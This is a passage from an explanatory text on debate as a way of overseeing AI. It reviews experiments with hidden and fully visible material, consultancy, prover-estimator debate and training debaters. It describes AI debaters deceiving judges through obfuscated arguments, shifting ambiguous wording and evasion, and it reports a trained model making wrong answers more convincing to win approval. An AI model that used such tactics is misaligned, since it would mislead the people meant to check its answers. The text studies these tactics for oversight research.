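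## The same tests with and without a hidden text

In early tests, Khan and colleagues hid nothing from the judge and had GPT-4 play both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks. On nine of them, GPT-4 did worse as a judge after a debate than when it answered the questions alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. The comparison was demanding because the solo score was the best that GPT-4 achieved with any of four kinds of prompt.

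Khan and colleagues also tried a capability gap, with GPT-4 as the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. On MMLU's exam questions, Claude 2 was no more accurate with the arguments than without them. They suspected that it was not good enough at weighing arguments. They also noted that a judge who knows something about the question can ignore the debate and answer from memory, and that a model defending a wrong answer to an exam question will often concede. Hiding a story from the judge makes it depend on the debaters, and a long story gives the dishonest debater something to quote.

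These tests were small. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made the first broad comparison of debates with and without hidden material.

### Nine tasks and four judges

They turned nine existing tests into questions with two possible answers and used 128 questions from each.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
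| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with two short programs as the answers | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles, with two chains of reasoning as the answers | Nothing |
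| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round each debater submitted the most persuasive of four candidate arguments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge for MMMU.

The table compares how accurate each judge is alone and after a debate. The last column covers the five text-only tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge.

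| Judge | Hidden article | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped three of the four and made roughly no difference for the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four did better when they read the article themselves than when they relied on debate, so even for the three it helped, debate only partly made up for not seeing the article.

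Even these debates called for some reasoning. In one BoolQ debate, the question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The dishonest debater argued that this made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. The judge had the decisive sentence but still had to notice that being part of the common bile duct would not make the cystic duct the same as it.

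When no text was hidden, Kenton and colleagues regard only the two middle judges as informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. Of the two middle judges, one benefited slightly from debate (p = 0.037) and the other showed no significant difference. If debate made no difference, a gap at least as large as the first would still turn up about 4% of the time, so one such result among four judges is weak evidence. On MMMU, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well alone as after a debate (p = 0.11).

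With the same debaters, debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro a more accurate judge when an article was hidden from it, but a less accurate one when no text was hidden. An experimenter who had run only the hidden-article tasks would have had no reason to expect the drop in accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. If so, some training in judging might help, but showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, which counts slightly against this explanation. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding did not help either, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then followed their own reasoning instead of better reasoning from the debaters.

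The strongest of these models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from early 2024, and current models are far better at the mathematics and science in these tasks. A current judge might make better use of a debate, or might not need one on questions this easy. Later experimenters, including Elasky and colleagues, have returned to problems that the judge can see in full.

### One science test in two forms

Stories differ from exam questions and logic puzzles in subject, difficulty and much else, so comparing the two groups of tasks does not isolate the effect of hiding an article from the judge. GPQA comes closest to isolating that effect because Kenton and colleagues used it in two forms. In the ordinary form, the debaters and the judge see only the question and the two answers. In the extractive form, the debaters also see an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer and can quote from it,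 with software checking the quotations. Both forms use the same subject, debaters and judges. The judge-alone baseline should also be the same, because without a debate the judge sees the same material in both forms.

Kenton and colleagues chart the accuracy for each task, but they analyse the tasks in groups and draw no separate conclusion from this pair. Any such conclusion would be rough, because with 128 questions the margin of error for a judge who is right about half the time could be as much as nine points.

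A clear difference between the two forms would also be hard to interpret, because the explanation adds to what the debaters know without taking anything away from the judge. Khan and colleagues tried debates on ordinary GPQA and had the impression that the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. GPT-4 could answer fewer than 40% of the original four-choice questions. Debaters who cannot solve a problem give the judge little to go on, so a better result with the explanation might only show that debate works better when the debaters know the answer.

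It helps to set out who has the explanation in each test:

| Who has the explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Debate on ordinary GPQA |
| Debaters only | Debate on GPQA-extractive |
| Judge only | Full-access baseline |
| Debaters and judge | No test |

Comparing the second row with the fourth would measure the effect of hiding the explanation. Kenton and colleagues ran the first and second rows, and comparing those measures the effect of informing the debaters.

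The explanation's content is also a problem. A science fiction story contains evidence for both answers and rarely states which is right, but a GPQA explanation is written to show that one answer is correct. The honest debater can quote its conclusion, while the dishonest debater has to find support in a text that supports the other answer. Kenton and colleagues note that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler.

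The form with the explanation also has a quotation checker, which gives the judge some quotations that are certain to be genuine, while in the ordinary form the judge has to assess every claim unaided. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a superhuman system would have anything like this checker.

A cleaner test would use questions that the debaters can answer without help. The experimenter would show or hide a neutral text, such as a textbook chapter, while keeping the debaters' knowledge the same in both conditions.

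### Better debaters and the judge's mistakes

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. To see whether this held beyond QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: the four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four arguments. The ratings came from 512 one-round match-ups spread evenly across the tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

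When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who cannot see the article depends more on what the debaters provide. The debaters generally found it easier to argue for the right answer than for the wrong one, particularly when nothing was hidden, but this advantage grew with their ratings only when the article was hidden.

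The main judge was at least as capable a model as any of the debaters, so the debaters had no capability advantage when nothing was hidden. The results with this judge therefore don't show that debaters' skill matters less under a capability gap. That conclusion may still be right, because the results were broadly similar when the judge was Gemini Pro 1.0, which was weaker than the best debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later used a similar setup to compare a wider range of judges and debaters.

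Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong answer although nothing was hidden from it. Half were logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, which give a list of simple statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. The two possible answers are a correct chain of reasoning and the same chain with its statements reversed, so that "is" becomes "is not" and vice versa.

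In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the mistake was a logical error by the judge. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The other failure was due to poor debating by the honest debater.

The 12 TruthfulQA debates went wrong for more varied reasons:

| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited their answer | 6 |
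| The honest debater argued poorly | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and focused on only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
| The judge needed outside information to decide | 1 |

The logic failures contrast sharply with the failures in the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, where bad logic was rare and the usual problem was the honest side's choice of quotations. The comparison is imperfect because the judges in that experiment were people and the tasks were different. Kenton and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their count does not show how often the judge followed the logic correctly. Even so, these 11 debates are clear examples of a limit on understanding. The judge had all the material in front of it, as Erin did with the ledger, so better quotations could not have helped. It often also had a debater pointing to the exact mistake,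 which Erin did not, and it still reached the wrong verdict.

### Letting the adviser choose the answer

Debate beat consultancy on every task, whether or not there was a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, however much the consultant knows. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that the result amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing "only the wrong side 50% of the time".

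A method can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge. On MMMU, the judge was significantly less accurate after consultancy than when answering alone. Debate did not cause a similar drop, but it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy either.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a stronger comparison, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Training rewards the adviser for convincing the judge. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, and the adviser can tell, even a dishonest adviser earns the highest reward by defending the truth. After training, the user can accept the adviser's choice as the answer.

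Roger argues that this could sometimes work better than debate. Suppose the debaters quote from a large collection of texts and do not know that the judge can read only Spanish. The judge cannot understand most of the quotations, so most debates end in a guess. An adviser who chooses an answer would still do best to defend the truth every time, because the judge might understand the quotation. The adviser's choice would then be right even when the judge could not confirm it.

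Roger's post drew two main objections in the replies. One came from a researcher who had used consultancy with assigned answers, split evenly between right and wrong. The researcher said the even split was meant to measure how much useful information each method gives the judge. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90% without supervising anyone. The researcher also argued that the fair comparison was with an equally open form of debate, since a debater trained to win would learn to choose its answer too. Roger agreed that debate would gain the same benefit when used for training.

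The second objection was that the truth may be no more convincing than a falsehood when nobody argues the other side. A non-expert might accept a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. This objection seems strongest for a capability gap. An adviser who has to quote from a hidden story is at a disadvantage when arguing for the wrong answer, because the story usually favours the right one. A false proof has no such disadvantage if the judge cannot follow either proof.

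Kenton and colleagues tested open versions of both methods by re-sorting their existing transcripts. For *open consultancy*, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. For *open debate*, they called the debater defending the model's choice the protagonist. That choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images.

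When the model had chosen correctly, judges did somewhat better with open consultancy. When it had chosen wrongly, they did much better with open debate, because an opponent was there to challenge the mistake. A judge's overall accuracy is

A = c × r + (1 − c) × w

where c is how often the adviser or protagonist chooses correctly, r is the judge's accuracy in those cases and w is the judge's accuracy in the others.

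Suppose r is 95% and w is 20% with open consultancy, while r is 85% and w is 50% with open debate. If the model chooses correctly 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 83% with open consultancy and 79% with open debate. If the model chooses correctly 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 65% with open consultancy and 71% with open debate. The two methods give the same accuracy when the model chooses correctly 75% of the time.

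Overall accuracy can therefore favour open consultancy just because the adviser is usually right. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article. But supervision matters most when the model is wrong, which is when an opponent helped. The model was wrong by mistake in these experiments, and nobody had trained it to mislead the judge. The experiments therefore do not test Roger's full proposal, which relies on training the adviser to be as convincing as possible.

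### A calculator for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy for a related reason. Current models usually choose the right answer, so a judge who trusts them blindly will look accurate. In a quick check on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth, without assuming how often it will do so.

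They run each method twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer once and for the false answer once. The *agent score difference* is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. A judge who believes everything gives an ASD of zero, because lying pays as well as telling the truth.

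Their experiment also introduced a new kind of gap, in access to tools. It used 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a less capable model and had no calculator.

To report their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a scoring rule based on squared errors, which makes the highest possible difference 2. For debate and for the judge alone, the difference equals 4p − 2, where p is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer, so average scores can be converted into average probabilities.

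| Method | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.229 | |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

Debate did best, but it raised the judge's average confidence in the right answer by only three to five percentage points. The demonstration used just 100 questions and one judge model. Debates with two turns and four turns gave similar results.

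Truth had a much larger advantage when the judge read one argument without asking questions than when it questioned a consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions made this judge easier to manipulate. If so, some of debate's large lead over consultancy in other experiments may come from questioning making a weak model a worse judge, as well as from the consultant having no opponent.

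The calculator probably contributed little to these results. Each method's scores in the table combine debaters with and without a calculator. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also designed the wrong answers to avoid simple arithmetic errors, because some debaters could use a calculator. The wrong answers relied on misunderstandings instead, such as reading "4 more than last time" as though last time had been 4 more. The gap in general ability between the debaters and GPT-4o-mini was larger than the gap created by the calculator.

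A tool can create either a knowledge gap or a capability gap. A search engine creates a knowledge gap because it gives the debaters facts that the judge lacks. A calculator gives them no new facts about the problem, since the judge could work out the same sum given enough time and care. It creates a capability gap, but one that comes from unequal access, like Dan's with the ledger. Software could close this gap by certifying the result, much as it certifies a quotation.

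A calculator gives correct arithmetic, but it does not help a judge who does not understand the problem well enough to know whether to add 4 or subtract it.

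## Judges who see everything but reason less well

A judge can see the whole question and still lack the expertise to answer it. Barnes and colleagues set up their 2019 debates at OpenAI this way. They had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, but settled on physics puzzles, partly because these involve concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. They thought debate would have to cope with such concepts.

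The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and need little mathematics. In one, the solver has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Anyone can picture the ice cube, but the researchers wanted puzzles that even clever, attentive people often get wrong.

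In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they later screened the judges. A judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but did not already know the physics.

The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. Barnes and colleagues stopped comparing debate with baselines and focused on finding failures and changing the rules to prevent them.

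Ambiguous wording caused many of these failures. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement does not. If it means the ice and the air together, it doesn't sink, because the air has left. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. It was hard to explain this trick in 250 characters to someone new to the subject.

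The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater taken from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it has to pick one meaning and risk exposing the flaw. Barnes and colleagues called this cross-examination, though it differs from the later proof method of the same name. Their version seemed to help in practice, but another failure remained.

### A flaw that neither side can find

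Elizabeth Barnes ran into this failure while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

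Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number constructed to be hard to factor. A computer can establish quickly that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime:

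1. If the number is not prime, it has a factor somewhere between 2 and its square root. Alice splits that range in two, at a point that makes a factor equally likely to be on either side.
2. She claims that neither part contains a factor.
3. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. To know which, he would need information about the factors that he cannot compute in any reasonable time, so he guesses.
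4. Alice splits the part he chose in the same way, and they continue.

RSA-2048 has exactly one factor in the range, but Bob cannot factor a number that large, so at each split he has to guess which half Alice's false claim is about. After ten splits, the chance that he is still pursuing a false claim is 1 in 1,024, and he needs roughly a thousand splits to get down to a single number. The judge therefore almost always ends up checking a true statement, and Alice wins. In the ledger example, the judge's task was equally easy, but the same halving method exposed Alice because Bob could add up each half and see which total was wrong.

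Bob could instead present a proof that the quick test for primes is reliable. Alice could reply that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but she doesn't know where, which is what Bob said about her argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this reply would persuade a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that finding a mistake in his proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if Alice can't find one, there probably isn't one.

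They were more worried about physics, where they constructed obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

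Honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it. However, Barnes and Christiano built these examples themselves and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

A debate about a hidden story would rarely reveal obfuscation. The debaters have the whole story, and a language model can search a few thousand words for the line that contradicts a false claim. If the honest side misses the line, a more careful debater could find it. A false answer would be hard to refute only if checking it meant combining a great many details, and an argument that long would exceed the usual length limits. Obfuscation requires a question that is hard for the debaters as well as the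 judge, so even a large capability gap will not expose it if the debaters find the question easy.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
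3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob gives new probabilities.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles the last and simplest claim.

Alice gains when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent between rounds or wrong at the end, but only if she correctly predicted the direction of his error. She also gains at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the whole question.

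Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to challenge one, he would miss the false one nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points, and if she repeats the trick in the next round, he will be off by about one. It now hurts Alice that she doesn't know which subclaim is false, because she cannot point to a probability that is badly wrong.

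Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining much from false answers, on average over the questions. This Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice if she makes a small, fixed number of subclaims per round. But the proof constructs him with a procedure that uses the right answers, so it doesn't show that training would find him.

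For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ is better.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the critic picks them at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, one error in a random place ruins the proof but gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

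However, the new rules let Bob defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving many of its steps slightly low probabilities. A true answer then loses if Alice has no sturdier argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a false answer cannot win by relying on a delicate argument. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep the new rules for less exact evidence.

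The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability. The work is entirely theoretical and assumes that the final human judgment is correct. It therefore addresses the limits of the debaters, but would not help Erin, who could not understand the ledger entry.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues let judges see the whole problem and used tasks that the debaters also often failed. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ collection and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees examples of one grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

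One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither condition assigns the models an answer to defend.

Elasky and colleagues' main measure is *macro-F1*, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%, because its score for incorrect solutions is zero.

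The last column of the table comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. It gives the share in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rate alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
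| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong solutions the more important error to reduce, because rewarding a wrong answer in training reinforces flawed reasoning.

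Part of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The original wording encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions after a consultancy. Simpler instructions improved the consultancy results and cut debate's lead to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so the gains on puzzles may also depend on the wording.

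### When the criticism is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarizing it. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken.

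Criticism helped when the critic could tell the judge something that the judge could not have worked out alone. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, since this was true of every debater, including those whose criticism did not help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a successful debate about a programming problem called "Construct a tree". The program has to arrange n nodes in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, where a node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from putting every other node directly below the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2n − 1.

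The proposer's program treated a total s as impossible only if it was less than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge then derived the minimum for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would accept this total, although three nodes cannot give a total below 5, so the judge rejected the program.

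The judge only had to follow one short argument about trees and trace one small case, not solve the original problem. A verified quotation could not have replaced this work, because the judge could already see the faulty line and it looked harmless.

In the failed example, a program used a formula that was correct for n = 1 and above but wrong for n = 0. The critic, from the gpt-oss pair, pointed this out. The judge made a table that appeared to check the program, and wrote in the row for n = 0 that the program handled this as a special case. The program had no such special case and would have printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

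Judges failed in a similar way on the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues examined, where they also ignored a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out. An experimenter who looked only at the verdict might conclude that the critic had missed the bug.

Five pairs are too few to confirm the two conditions, especially as both held in three pairs and neither held in the other two. The results therefore cannot show whether a good critic would help a judge who does not check, or whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself. The type of task may also matter, since both pairs that worked on puzzles benefited but only one of the three that worked on programming did.

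The experiment also provides little evidence about dishonest critics. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. This is good if the critic is honest, as these critics apparently were, because nobody had trained them to win. But a judge that follows its critic so closely might do badly with one that had learned to mislead it.

Longer debates did not help. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that extra rounds did not make judges more accurate in debates about stories the judges could not read. Later rounds may still be useful in training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

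They also tried mathematics problems with a single final answer. The models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they are unlikely to have memorised. A critic could therefore show that a step was wrong without showing that the answer was wrong. Debate can settle a question by narrowing it to one step only if the answer depends on that step.

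### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each debater defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

The experiments collected one judgment from each of 507 human participants across five conditions. Carro and colleagues first asked participants for a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and kept the numbers of right and wrong answers roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

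| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy corrected nearly as many wrong answers as debate did, but 44% of people who started with the right answer gave it up after a consultancy, compared with 11% after a debate. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

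As usual, the consultant had to defend the wrong statement half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy did.

Accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached in the hidden-story experiments. One likely reason is that these judges had no verified quotations. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one side said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side said research had shown that such flights were not viable, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges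 who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

Carro and colleagues present this as a capability gap because the debater has broader abilities than the judges. But they deliberately chose unfamiliar topics and told participants not to look anything up, so a knowledge gap remained even though they hid no document. Many of the questions depend on a single fact that a short encyclopedia article would supply, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. Carro and colleagues call the task structurally simple because its difficulty comes from the subject matter, not from long chains of reasoning.

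Most of the model judges had no such knowledge gap. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, and many answered correctly before the debate began. The table gives results for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
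| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people gained more than models that already knew the answers, and would mean that some of the human gain came from closing a knowledge gap.

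To put models in a position more like that of mistaken people, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false general belief and others a true one. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made little difference to the other three large models. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the debate unconvincing, or it may just have been following the first instruction.

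### A weak model in place of a person

Hidden-text designs can fail to detect harm from debate, because a judge whose accuracy starts near 50% has little to lose. Gemma 3 4B started at 72% and lost about 25 points, so an automated system that used it as a judge would have been more accurate without the debates.

It is also easier to find out why a judge went wrong when the judge can see everything. If a judge who has not read the story rejects a true claim, the honest debater may have failed to quote the right line, or the judge may have failed to understand it. The judge in the n = 0 debate had both the program and the objection, so a lack of evidence cannot explain its mistake.

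The disadvantage is that most of these judges are weak models standing in for people who supervise a much stronger system. People became more accurate after reading debates from the same set that made Gemma less accurate. Changing the instructions halved debate's measured benefit for one of the Qwen judges, and a human judge might be less sensitive to the wording. People also have weaknesses. Barnes and Christiano had trouble with inattentive online workers, whereas a model can trace a program for as long as its budget allows.

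A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail on the same debate. The judge in the n = 0 example invented a line of code, which a programmer with the program open would be unlikely to do. A programmer who doubted the critic could also have run the program with n = 0 and seen it print 4.

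## Training debaters under each kind of gap

Most debate experiments leave out the training that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the judge's verdict is the reward. The ultimate test of that training is whether the system learns to answer correctly from thousands of verdicts.

Training also puts the judge under much more pressure than prompting does. A prompted debater uses whatever arguments it generates, whereas training reinforces any argument that wins, including one that wins because the judge made a mistake.

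In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou trained a small model without an opponent to answer school mathematics problems, using a judge's approval as the reward. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Wrong answers became more convincing, and on a sample of problems the original judge accepted 65% of them before training and 89% after one round. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge became no more lenient.

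### Self-play on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University trained debaters under a knowledge gap. Earlier training by Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had made debaters more persuasive but had not clearly made the judge more accurate. The new debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, and could read a story from the QuALITY dataset. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable but could not read the story, so the debaters' only advantage was their access to it.

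Before any special training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. To make it harder to exploit, the researchers trained it on verdicts that people had given in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They then trained the debaters:

1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.
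2. It debated a copy of itself for two turns. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge read every finished debate. A speech's score, r, was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer over all the debates that followed from that speech.
4. Training made the better speech of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

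Step 4 used a version of *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. The standard method uses only the information that one output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was, and set the target preference for the first speech at

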